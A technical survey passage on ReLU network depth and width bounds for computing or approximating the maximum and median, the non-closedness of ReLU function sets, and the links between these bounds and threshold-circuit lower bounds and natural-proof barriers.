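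Safran and colleagues proved the matching lower bound with Mantel's theorem and random inputs. For large enough $d$, every network with two hidden layers of width at most $d^2/5$ and weights at most exponential in $d$ has an average squared error of at least order $d^{-c}$ for some constant $c$. Approximation to this accuracy therefore requires width of order $d^2$, as exact computation does in the first layer.

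Unlike the exact bound, the approximation bound gets weaker as the second layer gets wider, because a wider second layer can approximate the maximum of three numbers more closely once the first layer is removed.

### Batches

As with the exact blocks, we can use the two-layer network to find the maximum of each small batch of inputs and then repeat this with the results. A batch of $b$ numbers takes $b^2$ first-layer neurons in the simple version of $N_\alpha$. As fewer numbers remain, the batches can grow without making the network wider. For $d = 32{,}768$:

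| Hidden layers | Numbers coming in | Batch size | Batches | Widest layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 32,768 | 2 | 16,384 | 65,536 |
| 3 and 4 | 16,384 | 4 | 4,096 | 65,536 |
| 5 and 6 | 4,096 | 16 | 256 | 65,536 |
| 7 and 8 | 256 | 256 | 1 | 65,536 |

The knockout tournament for this many inputs has fifteen hidden layers and width 49,152.

With width $n$ and $s$ numbers left, the batches have size $n/s$, and $s^2/n$ numbers remain afterwards. Apart from constants, this is the recursion that Turán's theorem gave for the lower bounds, and the batches work like the groups in an algorithm that finds a maximum in rounds of comparisons. Safran and colleagues obtain networks with $2L - 2$ hidden layers and width at most

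$$20\, d^{\,1 + \frac{1}{2^{L-1} - 1}}$$

for every $L$ from 2 to $\lceil \log_2(\log_2 d + 1) \rceil + 1$ and every $d \ge 58$. At the upper end of this range, the width is at most $40d$ and the number of hidden layers is $2\lceil \log_2(\log_2 d + 1)\rceil$, which is ten for a billion inputs.

The exponent is the same as in the exact lower bound for $L$ hidden layers, but the approximating network uses almost twice as many layers, because each round takes one layer to compare and another to select. The table omits constant factors. The lower bounds for approximation assume the accuracies and weights given above.

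| Hidden layers | Exact computation needs width | Approximation needs width | Width that suffices to approximate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $d^2$ | $d^2$ | $d^2$ |
| 4 | $d^{8/7}$ | $d$ | $d^{4/3}$ |
| 6 | $d^{32/31}$ | $d$ | $d^{8/7}$ |

Safran and colleagues left open whether approximation needs more than linear width with more than two hidden layers. Their proof does not extend easily, because it places the free inputs in a cube of side $d^{-6}$. The probability that $r$ random inputs all fall into this cube is $d^{-6r}$, or $d^{-18}$ for three inputs. For three hidden layers, the clique has to grow with $d$, so this argument would rule out only exponentially small errors.

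### Constant depth by way of the median

Dutta, Safran and Valiant (2026), in *The Median is Easier than it Looks*, constructed a network with 45 hidden layers and width proportional to $d$ that approximates the median of $d$ inputs. On the unit cube its average squared error is at most

$$\varepsilon + \exp\!\big(-d^{\Omega(1)}\big),$$

where the second term is exponentially small in some fixed power of $d$, and the weights are of order $d^2/\varepsilon$. The paper appeared in February 2026. Batches alone do not work for the median. The batches $(1,2,9)$, $(3,4,8)$ and $(5,6,7)$ have medians 2, 4 and 6, whose median is 4, but the median of all nine numbers is 5.

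Dutta and colleagues therefore discard inputs that are unlikely to be the answer. For the maximum, the method has three stages. Suppose there are $d = 10^{10}$ inputs:

1. Take $\sqrt d = 100{,}000$ of the inputs and find their maximum with the quadratic network, which needs width of order $d$ for this many. Set every input below this value to zero. About 100,000 inputs remain on average.
2. Pick $d^{0.4} = 10{,}000$ of the remaining inputs, find their maximum and again set everything smaller to zero. About $d^{0.1} = 10$ inputs remain. This takes a special subnetwork, because the nonzero inputs are scattered over all $d$ positions.
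3. Add up the positions in groups so that the list shrinks to at most $\sqrt d$ entries, with no two survivors in the same group. The quadratic network then finds the maximum of this short list.

A fixed grouping could put two survivors together, so the third stage tries a whole family of groupings (hash functions) in parallel. For each one, the network counts the nonzero entries before and after grouping. If the counts agree, no two survivors share a group, and the network passes that list on.

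The network is deterministic, but its inputs are independent and uniform, so the inputs at any fixed set of 100,000 positions are a random sample. More than $t\sqrt d$ inputs survive the first stage only if the $\sqrt d$ sampled inputs include none of the $t\sqrt d$ largest, which happens with probability about $e^{-t}$. If $t$ is a small power of $d$, this probability is exponentially small in that power. Larger weights do not help when the sample misses the largest inputs, so they cannot reduce the error to zero.

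If we add $d-1$ ones to $d$ numbers from $[0,1]$, the median of all $2d-1$ numbers is the maximum of the original $d$. Fixing the extra inputs at 1 therefore turns a network that computes the median exactly into a maximum network of the same depth and width, so the exact hierarchy also holds for the median, with the constant 1/40 in place of 1/10. This argument fails for average error, because the points with those inputs fixed at 1 are a negligible part of the cube, and the median network could be wrong on them. Dutta and colleagues instead draw the extra inputs from $[1,2]$ and use the median network on $[0,2]^{2d-1}$. A random point there has exactly $d$ coordinates below 1 with probability about $1/\sqrt{\pi d}$, so the average error on such points is at most about $\sqrt{\pi d}$ times the overall average. With the rescaling, the loss is at most a factor of $8\sqrt{\pi d}$.

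A floor that is exponentially small in a power of $d$ stays exponentially small after this loss, so networks with 45 hidden layers and linear width approximate $\mathrm{Max}_d$ to any accuracy of the form $d^{-c}$ for large $d$. Approximation to polynomially small error with linear width therefore does not need $\log \log d$ layers. Nobody had proved that approximation with linear width needs that depth, which came from the best construction and, for exact computation, from Safran's theorem. It is open whether constant depth suffices with linear width if the error must go to zero for a fixed $d$ by increasing the weights alone, as in the batch construction.

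With 45 hidden layers, computing the maximum exactly needs more than linear width for large enough $d$, but approximating it does not. The error tolerance therefore affects the width needed at this depth, although Safran took the matching exponents as evidence that the difficulty of the maximum lies in its structure and not in the error tolerance.

The difference is theoretical for any realistic number of inputs, because the batch construction with linear width has fewer than 45 hidden layers for every $d$ of up to a million digits. Dutta and colleagues did not try to reduce the depth, and the smallest depth at which linear width suffices is between 3 and 45 hidden layers.

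### Where the Turán proof needs exactness

The exact proof removes the biases near a point where all inputs tie, such as $(\tfrac12, \dots, \tfrac12)$, and scales the result up to all of $\mathbb{R}^d$. Suppose the network is only within $\eta$ of $\mathrm{Max}_d$ at every point of the cube. Let $r$ be the radius of a ball around the tie in which no neuron with a nonzero bias switches. In this ball the bias-free network is within $2\eta$ of the maximum, since the output constant can also be off by $\eta$. At distance $R$ from the origin, scaling turns this into an error of up to

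$$\frac{2\eta R}{r} .$$

The substitution for two hidden layers requires $R$ to be at least $3(2W)^{d-3}$, and how small $r$ can be depends on the network's biases. The product is zero for any $R$ and $r$ when $\eta = 0$, but for a fixed $\eta > 0$ it can be arbitrarily large, depending on the network.

A network for two inputs shows the failure:

$$N(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + [\,x_1 - x_2 - \eta\,]_+ .$$

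The network is within $\eta$ of $\max(x_1, x_2)$ everywhere. Its only switching neuron has the negative bias $-\eta$ at the tie, so removing the biases deletes that neuron and leaves the function $x_2$, which is off by 1,000 at the input $(1000, 0)$.

The network $N_\alpha$ fails in a more extreme way. Near the point where all inputs equal $\tfrac12$, all second-layer neurons are on, and the network computes

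$$\sum_i x_i - \alpha \sum_{i<j} |x_i - x_j| .$$

With the biases removed, the network with three inputs and $\alpha = 100$ outputs $-199$ at $(1,0,0)$, where the maximum is 1. This hardly affects the average error, because the neighbourhood of a complete tie is a tiny part of the cube. The probability that ten uniform random inputs all lie within 0.1 of one another is about nine in a billion. The proof for approximation therefore keeps the biases and all inputs inside the cube.

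### Functions that narrow networks approach but do not compute

An exact lower bound implies an approximation bound if the set of functions that networks of a fixed shape compute on a cube is closed, meaning that it contains every limit of its members. Any function outside a closed set lies at a positive distance from it, so every network of that shape would approximate such a function with at least some fixed positive error.

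Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender proved that the set of functions computed by ReLU networks of a fixed size with one hidden layer is closed when distance is measured by the maximum error. They conjectured the same for deeper ReLU networks, but two papers disproved this in the autumn of 2026. For the average squared error, the set is not closed even with one hidden layer, because $\alpha[t]_+ - \alpha[t - 1/\alpha]_+$ approaches a discontinuous step function as $\alpha$ grows.

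Lindsey (2026), in *The Geometry of Limits in ReLU Network Function Spaces*, gives an example with two inputs and hidden layers of widths 3 and 2. Claude Opus 5.5 found it in a search that Lindsey directed. The first layer computes $u_1 = [x_1]_+$, $u_2 = [x_2]_+$ and $u_3 = [x_1 + x_2]_+$. With $g = u_1 + u_2 - u_3$, the network is

$$f_M = [\,Mg - 4u_1 + u_2 + 2u_3\,]_+ - [\,Mg - 2u_1 + 4u_2\,]_+ .$$

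The function $g$ is zero where both inputs have the same sign and positive where they have opposite signs. Where $g = 0$, $M$ has no effect, and the two second-layer neurons turn on or off independently. Where $g > 0$, a large enough $M$ turns both neurons on, and $Mg$ cancels in the difference between their outputs. At $(1, -0.1)$, for example, the network's output is $0$ for $M = 10$ and $-0.2$ for every $M \ge 22$. As $M$ grows, $f_M$ approaches the following function $F$, with an error of at most $4\|x\|/(M-2)$ at $x$.

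| Part of the plane | $F(x_1, x_2)$ |
|---|---|
| $x_1 \le 0$, $x_2 \le 0$ | $0$ |
| $x_1 \ge 0$, $0 \le x_2 \le x_1/2$ | $0$ |
| $x_1 \ge 0$, $x_1/2 \le x_2 \le 2x_1/3$ | $2x_1 - 4x_2$ |
| $x_1 \ge 0$, $x_2 \ge 2x_1/3$ | $-x_2$ |
| $x_1 \le 0$, $x_2 \ge -x_1$ | $2x_1 - x_2$ |
| $x_1 \le 0$, $0 \le x_2 \le -x_1$ | $-3x_2$ |
| $x_1 \ge 0$, $-x_1 \le x_2 \le 0$ | $2x_2$ |
| $x_1 \ge 0$, $x_2 \le -x_1$ | $-2x_1$ |

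No network with widths 3 and 2 computes $F$. The main case of the proof assumes that all three first-layer neurons switch along lines through the origin. If a point $x$ lies on none of these lines, each neuron is active at exactly one of $x$ and $-x$, so one of the two points has at most one active neuron. If that point is close to the origin, the network has no ridge through it, because at most one first-layer output is nonzero there. But $F$ has ridges along both halves of the lines $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = 0$ and $x_1 + x_2 = 0$, so these must be the three switching lines.

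The first layer then does not switch inside the first quadrant, so each of the two ridges there needs its own second-layer neuron. $F$ is zero between the horizontal axis and the lower ridge, and two neurons with different switching lines cannot cancel on a whole region, so both neurons are off there. Neither switches on the axis, so both are still off just below it, which contradicts $F = 2x_2$ there. Lindsey excludes the other cases, in which a first-layer neuron acts as a linear function near the origin, by comparing slopes.

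Martinet and Bungert (2026), in *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks*, independently constructed an example with widths 4 and 6. Their networks converge even in norms that also measure the error in the slopes. The limit in both examples is piecewise linear, so a wider network with two hidden layers computes it exactly, but at the given widths there is no best approximation. Martinet and Bungert show that if we train such a network to fit their limit function, the loss can get as close to zero as we like but never reach it, and the weights grow without bound along any sequence of networks whose loss tends to zero.

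So even if computing the maximum exactly requires a certain width, narrower two-layer networks might still approximate it arbitrarily well. The lower bound of Safran and colleagues rules this out for widths up to $d^2/5$ when $d$ is large, but only if the weights are at most exponential in $d$. Zimmermann notes that Lu's preprint on the first layer studies width thresholds for both approximation and exact representation.

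## Boolean inputs, threshold circuits and barriers to stronger bounds

The lower bounds for $\mathrm{Max}_d$ all assume that the inputs are real numbers. If every input is 0 or 1, the maximum is the logical OR of the inputs, and a single ReLU neuron computes it for every $d$:

$$\mathrm{Max}_d(x) = 1 - [\,1 - (x_1 + \dots + x_d)\,]_+ .$$

If all inputs are 0, the neuron outputs 1 and the network outputs 0. If at least one input is 1, the neuron is off and the network outputs 1. The formula fails between these points. At $(0.5, 0.5)$, for example, it gives 1.

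Computing the maximum is also easy on a small grid, where each input is a whole number from 0 to $m$. The maximum is the number of levels $j = 1, \dots, m$ that at least one input reaches. The difference $[x_i - (j-1)]_+ - [x_i - j]_+$ is 1 if $x_i \ge j$ and 0 otherwise, so these bits can be computed from a first layer of $dm$ neurons, and a second layer of $m$ neurons applies the OR formula to each level. For 10,000 inputs between 0 and 255, the first layer has 2.55 million neurons, whereas a network with two hidden layers that is correct on the whole cube needs at least 24,995,000 neurons in its first layer.

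Each first-layer neuron in the grid network depends on a single input, so none switches where two inputs tie. Exact computation on the cube is hard because the network must have the right crease wherever two continuously varying inputs tie.

### Threshold circuits

Complexity theorists have long studied a model similar to ReLU networks for computing with bits. A threshold gate with weights $w$ and threshold $b$ outputs 1 if $w \cdot x > b$ and 0 otherwise. A threshold circuit is a network of such gates whose inputs are bits. Its depth counts the output gate, so a layered circuit of depth $D$ has $D - 1$ hidden layers. The class $\mathrm{TC}^0$ contains the functions that threshold circuits of some fixed depth can compute with a number of gates polynomial in the number of inputs $n$. Addition, multiplication, division and sorting are in $\mathrm{TC}^0$.

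Very little is known about what these circuits cannot do. $\mathrm{TC}^0$ lies inside $\mathrm{NC}^1$, the class of functions that circuits of two-input gates compute in logarithmic depth, but nobody has proved that the two classes differ. Chen, Tal and Wang (2026) list a much weaker separation as a big open problem: finding a function outside $\mathrm{TC}^0$ in $\mathrm{E}^{\mathrm{NP}}$, the class of functions computable in exponential time with access to a solver for NP problems. In *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits*, they proved that some function in $\mathrm{E}^{\mathrm{NP}}$ needs more than $n^{2.5-\varepsilon}$ gates for every $\varepsilon > 0$ when the circuits have depth 2 and unrestricted weights. Nag's *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds for SYM∘THR and THR∘THR* (2026) gives a lower bound of almost $n^3$ on the number of wires, the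 connections between gates and inputs.

ReLU networks can imitate threshold circuits cheaply. Every threshold gate on bits has an equivalent with integer weights, for which $z = w \cdot x - b$ is an integer and

$$[z]_+ - [z-1]_+$$

is 1 if $z \ge 1$ and 0 if $z \le 0$. Two ReLU neurons therefore replace one gate. So if no ReLU network of polynomial size and constant depth computes some Boolean function, no threshold circuit of that kind does either.

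### Parity and the maximum

The parity of $n$ bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Saks (1997), in *Size–Depth Tradeoffs for Threshold Circuits*, proved that a threshold circuit of depth $D$ needs at least

$$n^{\,1 + c\,\theta^{-D}}$$

wires to compute it, where $c > 0$ is a constant and $\theta = 1 + \sqrt 2 \approx 2.41$. Known circuits for parity have a wire count of the same form, with $\theta \approx 1.62$.

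Like Safran's induction for $\mathrm{Max}_d$, the proof fixes some inputs so that the first layer collapses, then repeats the step. If the first layer has $\delta$ wires per input, a suitable choice of fixed bits leaves a fraction $1/(4\delta^2 + 2)$ of the inputs free and makes every first-layer gate depend on at most one free input. The next layer can then take the inputs directly. With $\delta$ neurons per input, the step from Turán's theorem leaves a fraction $1/(2\delta + 1)$ free. For large $\delta$, each step of the parity argument roughly cubes the number of wires per remaining input, while each step of the Turán argument roughly squares the number of neurons per remaining input. The simplest version of the parity bound therefore has $\theta = 3$, and Safran's hierarchy has $\theta = 2$. Impagliazzo and colleagues lowered 3 to 2.41 with a more careful induction.

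The table uses their simplest version and omits constant factors. It also includes their lower bound on the number of gates.

| Hidden layers | Wires for parity, threshold circuits | Gates for parity, threshold circuits | Width for $\mathrm{Max}_d$, ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $n^{9/8}$ | $n^{1/4}$ | $d^2$ |
| 3 | $n^{27/26}$ | $n^{1/6}$ | $d^{4/3}$ |
| 4 | $n^{81/80}$ | $n^{1/8}$ | $d^{8/7}$ |

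Safran notes that the exponents for the maximum are larger, although they count neurons, not wires, and suggests that this could open new routes to circuit lower bounds. However, the columns concern different functions, each of which is easy in the other model. A single threshold gate computes the OR of any number of bits, which is their maximum. A ReLU network computes parity with two hidden layers and only $3n$ wires. The single neuron in its first layer outputs the sum $s = x_1 + \dots + x_n$, and the $n$ neurons in its second layer apply the fold of Montúfar and colleagues to $s$. The fold is a zigzag that equals 0 at even integers and 1 at odd ones. The superlinear wire bound for parity fails for ReLU networks because a neuron can output the whole sum, while a gate outputs only one bit. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) shows that the bound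 also fails for sigmoid circuits of depth 3 or more.

The bound for $\mathrm{Max}_d$ does not carry over to threshold circuits that receive the inputs in binary. One gate can compare two $b$-bit numbers, using powers of two as weights. A circuit of depth 3 with about $d^2 + db + b$ gates can then compute the maximum. Its first layer compares every ordered pair, the second copies the bits of any number at least as large as all others, and the third merges the copies. Safran's proof does not apply to this circuit because it concerns neurons that receive each number as a single input and substitutes arbitrarily large numbers.

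### How close the parity bound is to a major separation

A slightly smaller $\theta$ would have large consequences if the bound held for certain functions. Chen and Tell (2018), in *Bootstrapping Results for Threshold Circuits “Just Beyond” Known Lower Bounds*, consider three $\mathrm{NC}^1$-complete problems, meaning that every problem in $\mathrm{NC}^1$ reduces to each of them. One is to multiply $n$ permutations of five objects. If, for every $c > 1$, there are infinitely many depths $D$ at which one of these problems needs more than $n^{1 + c^{-D}}$ wires, then $\mathrm{TC}^0 \ne \mathrm{NC}^1$.

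The reason is that small circuits for short lists of permutations can be combined into circuits with few wires for long lists. Suppose that circuits of depth $D_0$ with $m^3$ wires could multiply $m$ permutations. To multiply $n$ of them, we divide the list into blocks, replace each block with its product, and repeat with larger blocks as the list gets shorter, as in the batch construction for approximating $\mathrm{Max}_d$. With $s$ permutations left and blocks of size $m$, a round takes $(s/m)\,m^3 = s\,m^2$ wires. If we allow $n^{1+a}$ wires per round, the first blocks have size $n^{a/2}$, and the ratio of allowed wires to remaining permutations rises from $n^a$ to $n^{3a/2}$. The exponent of this ratio grows by half in every round, so $r$ rounds are enough if $a$ is about $(2/3)^r$. The resulting circuit has depth $rD_0$ and about $n^{1+a}$ wires in each round, and a lower bound with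 $c$ close enough to 1 rules it out. The same argument works for any other polynomial in place of $m^3$, with a different $c$.

The known bound with 2.41 also holds for these three problems, since parity reduces to them. As of August 2026, the online open-problem list *TC0 wires* reported no published improvement on 2.41. A value of about 1.18 would be enough to rule out depth-2 circuits of cubic size. Safran's value of 2 would be too large for this even if it applied to threshold circuits, and Safran doubts whether the Turán argument can go below 2.

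### A function on bits that needs many layers

The bound for the maximum disappears on bits, but other functions of bits do require deep ReLU networks. Krishnan and Mossel (2026), in *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*, consider

$$P(x) = \prod_{i \,:\, x_i = 1} \sqrt{p_i}, \qquad x \in \{0,1\}^n ,$$

where $p_i$ is the $i$-th prime number. With three bits the possible values are $1, \sqrt2, \sqrt3, \sqrt5, \sqrt6, \sqrt{10}, \sqrt{15}$ and $\sqrt{30}$.

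A deep network builds the product one factor at a time. Let $a$ be the product so far, and let $M$ be at least as large as any value the product can take. The next value is

$$[\,a - M x_i\,]_+ + [\,a\sqrt{p_i} - M(1 - x_i)\,]_+ .$$

If $x_i = 0$, the second neuron is off and the sum is $a$. If $x_i = 1$, the first neuron is off and the sum is $a\sqrt{p_i}$. So $n$ hidden layers of two neurons each suffice if every layer is connected to the inputs. In an ordinary layered network, extra neurons must carry forward the bits not yet used, so the width is $n + 1$.

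The lower bound uses the paths from an input or a bias through the network to the output. The network's output is a sum over the paths whose neurons are all on, where each path contributes the product of its weights times the value at its start. On bits, the starting value is 0 or 1, so for every $x$ the output is a sum of some of these weight products, which do not depend on $x$.

By a theorem of Besicovitch, the $2^n$ values of $P$ are linearly independent over the rational numbers. Each value is a sum of numbers on the list, so the list must have at least $2^n$ entries. A network with $L$ hidden layers of width $w \ge n$ has on the order of $w^{L+1}$ paths, so $w^{L+1} = \Omega(2^n)$. Krishnan and Mossel write this as $w^D = \Omega(2^n)$, where $D = L + 1$ counts the output layer. The bound requires no restriction on the weights.

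The bound is close to the truth at every depth. Instead of one bit, a layer can process a group of $g$ bits with $2^g$ neurons, one for each pattern. Each neuron subtracts $M$ times the number of bits that differ from its pattern, so only the neuron with the matching pattern can be on. This gives $n/g$ hidden layers. For $n = 100$, the exact path count gives:

| Hidden layers | Width at least | Width that suffices |
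|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 112 trillion | about 1,126 trillion |
| 5 | about 417,000 | 1,048,656 |
| 10 | 646 | 1,114 |
| 20 | 26 | 127 |

This result holds only for exact computation. A network with rational weights cannot compute $P$ at any size, because its outputs on bits are rational. Krishnan and Mossel point out that polynomial-size threshold circuits of constant depth can compute the first $N$ binary digits of $P(x)$ for any $N$ polynomial in $n$. Such a circuit adds the logarithms of the chosen factors, where each logarithm is one of two stored constants, and then applies the exponential function through a truncated Taylor series. ReLU networks can imitate these circuits, so they can approximate $P$ with exponentially small error using a constant number of layers and polynomially many neurons. In contrast, the quadratic width bound for $\mathrm{Max}_d$ with two hidden layers still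 holds when polynomially small error is allowed, at least for weights of at most exponential size.

### What stronger separations would settle

The bounds for $P$ and $\mathrm{Max}_d$ apply to exact computation, and those for the maximum are only polynomial. A stronger result would give a function that polynomial-width networks can approximate at one constant depth but not at a smaller one. Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers*, showed that finding such a function when the shallower networks have three or more hidden layers would solve old open problems about threshold circuits.

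A class of networks approximates a function of $d$ inputs well if it can achieve an average squared error below any chosen $1/\mathrm{poly}(d)$. Suppose that polynomial-width networks with $L'$ hidden layers approximate some function well but those with $L$ hidden layers do not, where $L' > L \ge 3$. Then some Boolean function has polynomial-size threshold circuits of depth $3L' + 4$ but no polynomial-size ones of depth $L - 1$.

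The theorem places no limit on the weights. It assumes that the function's values have polynomial size, apart from a negligible part, and that nearly all inputs lie in a cube of polynomial size. The distribution also must not concentrate any coordinate on extremely short intervals given the others. A similar theorem covers inputs from a grid.

The proof turns the deeper network into a threshold circuit with a thin layer of conversion on each side:

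1. Round every input to a multiple of $1/p(d)$ for a suitable polynomial $p$. The network may be extremely steep in places, so rounding could change its output a lot. But along a line parallel to an axis the network has only polynomially many pieces, and after clipping its output to $[-B, B]$, a piece with slope above $\gamma$ has length at most $2B/\gamma$. A random input is therefore unlikely to be near a steep piece.
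2. Replace the weights with numbers of polynomially many binary digits that give almost the same outputs on the rounded inputs.
3. Carry out the network's additions and multiplications on binary digits with a threshold circuit, and convert the result back to a real number.

If a threshold circuit of depth $L - 1$ computed the same Boolean function as the circuit in the third step, substituting it there would give a good approximation with $L$ hidden layers, contrary to the assumption. The construction also shows that, in this setting, $3L + 5$ hidden layers with weights of polynomial size can approximate whatever $L$ hidden layers with huge weights can.

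| Hidden layers that fail | Circuit depth that would fail | Status of the circuit problem |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | open for unrestricted weights |
| 4 | 3 | open |
| 5 or more | 4 or more | open, and natural proofs cannot solve it under standard assumptions |

Two hidden layers are not on this list, so the theorem is not a barrier to separating them from a larger constant depth. But Vardi and Shamir also showed that earlier methods cannot prove such a separation. The hard functions in earlier results for continuous inputs depended only on the length of the input vector or on a single coordinate. For such functions, two hidden layers are as powerful as any constant number, up to polynomial factors and under suitable assumptions on the input distribution.

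*Size and Depth Separation in Approximating Benign Functions with Neural Networks* (Vardi, Reichman and colleagues, 2021) extends the barrier to lower bounds alone, with no requirement that a deeper network of constant depth can approximate the function. It calls a function benign if its Lipschitz constant is polynomial in $d$ and an algorithm can compute it to polynomial precision in exponential time. If some benign function has no good approximation by polynomial-size networks with $L \ge 3$ hidden layers, then some function computable in exponential time has no polynomial-size threshold circuits of depth $L - 1$. Whether such a function exists is open even for circuits of depth 2.

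Both conditions matter. Telgarsky's sawtooth is easy to compute, but its Lipschitz constant is exponential. A counting argument shows that there are 1-Lipschitz functions that no polynomial-size network with weights of polynomially many digits can approximate, because 1-Lipschitz functions outnumber such networks even when functions within a small error of each other are counted as one. But the argument does not identify a particular function, so it does not show that any of these functions can be computed in exponential time.

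A similar barrier applies to the total number of neurons at any depth. If networks with on the order of $d \log^2 d$ neurons could not approximate some benign function computable in polynomial time, then some polynomial-time Boolean function would have no threshold circuits of linear size. In 2021, no polynomial-time Boolean function was known to lack linear-size circuits even when the gates were ordinary two-input gates. In November 2026, OpenAI published a superlinear lower bound for testing whether all items in a list are different, and Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) extends it to circuits of two-input gates. The same bound does not follow for threshold circuits, because one threshold gate can take all the inputs at once.

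### Natural proofs

There is also a known reason why the circuit problems are hard for five or more hidden layers. Razborov and Rudich studied lower-bound proofs that find a property of Boolean functions that no function in the circuit class has. They called such a proof natural if a noticeable fraction of all functions have the property and if we can test for it in time polynomial in the size of the function's truth table, which lists all $2^n$ outputs.

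A property of this kind cannot exist if the circuit class contains pseudorandom functions, which are functions with a secret key that no efficient test can tell from random ones. Every function in the class lacks the property while many random functions have it, so testing for it would distinguish the two. Naor and Reingold, and Krause and Lucks, constructed candidate pseudorandom functions that threshold circuits of depth 4 can compute. If these candidates are secure, no natural proof gives superpolynomial lower bounds for threshold circuits of depth 4 or more.

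Krishnan and Mossel's proof is not a natural proof, because it uses the real values of $P$ rather than a truth table of bits. They suggest looking for functions whose values stay far from rationally dependent even after rounding, and note that succeeding with Boolean outputs would be as hard as proving a new circuit lower bound.

### How the known bounds avoid the barriers

Each of the lower bounds for ReLU networks misses at least one condition of the theorems by Vardi and colleagues:

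| Lower bound | Condition it does not meet |
|---|---|
| One hidden layer cannot compute $\mathrm{Max}_3$ | It concerns one hidden layer and exact computation |
| Telgarsky's sawtooth | The function is exponentially steep, and the deep network's depth is not constant |
| Approximating $x^2$ | Polynomial width suffices for polynomially small error at any fixed depth |
| Exponential gaps in *Every Layer Counts* | The inputs lie exponentially far from the origin |
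| Safran's hierarchy for $\mathrm{Max}_d$ | The bound on the width is only polynomial |
| Depth bounds for $\mathrm{Max}_d$ with restricted weights | They concern exact computation |
| Krishnan and Mossel's product | It concerns exact computation |

A superpolynomial lower bound on the width needed to compute $\mathrm{Max}_d$ exactly with two hidden layers would also avoid these barriers, because of its small depth and because it would concern only exact computation, since polynomial width is enough to approximate the maximum at that depth. The known circuit problems therefore do not explain why nobody has proved such a bound.
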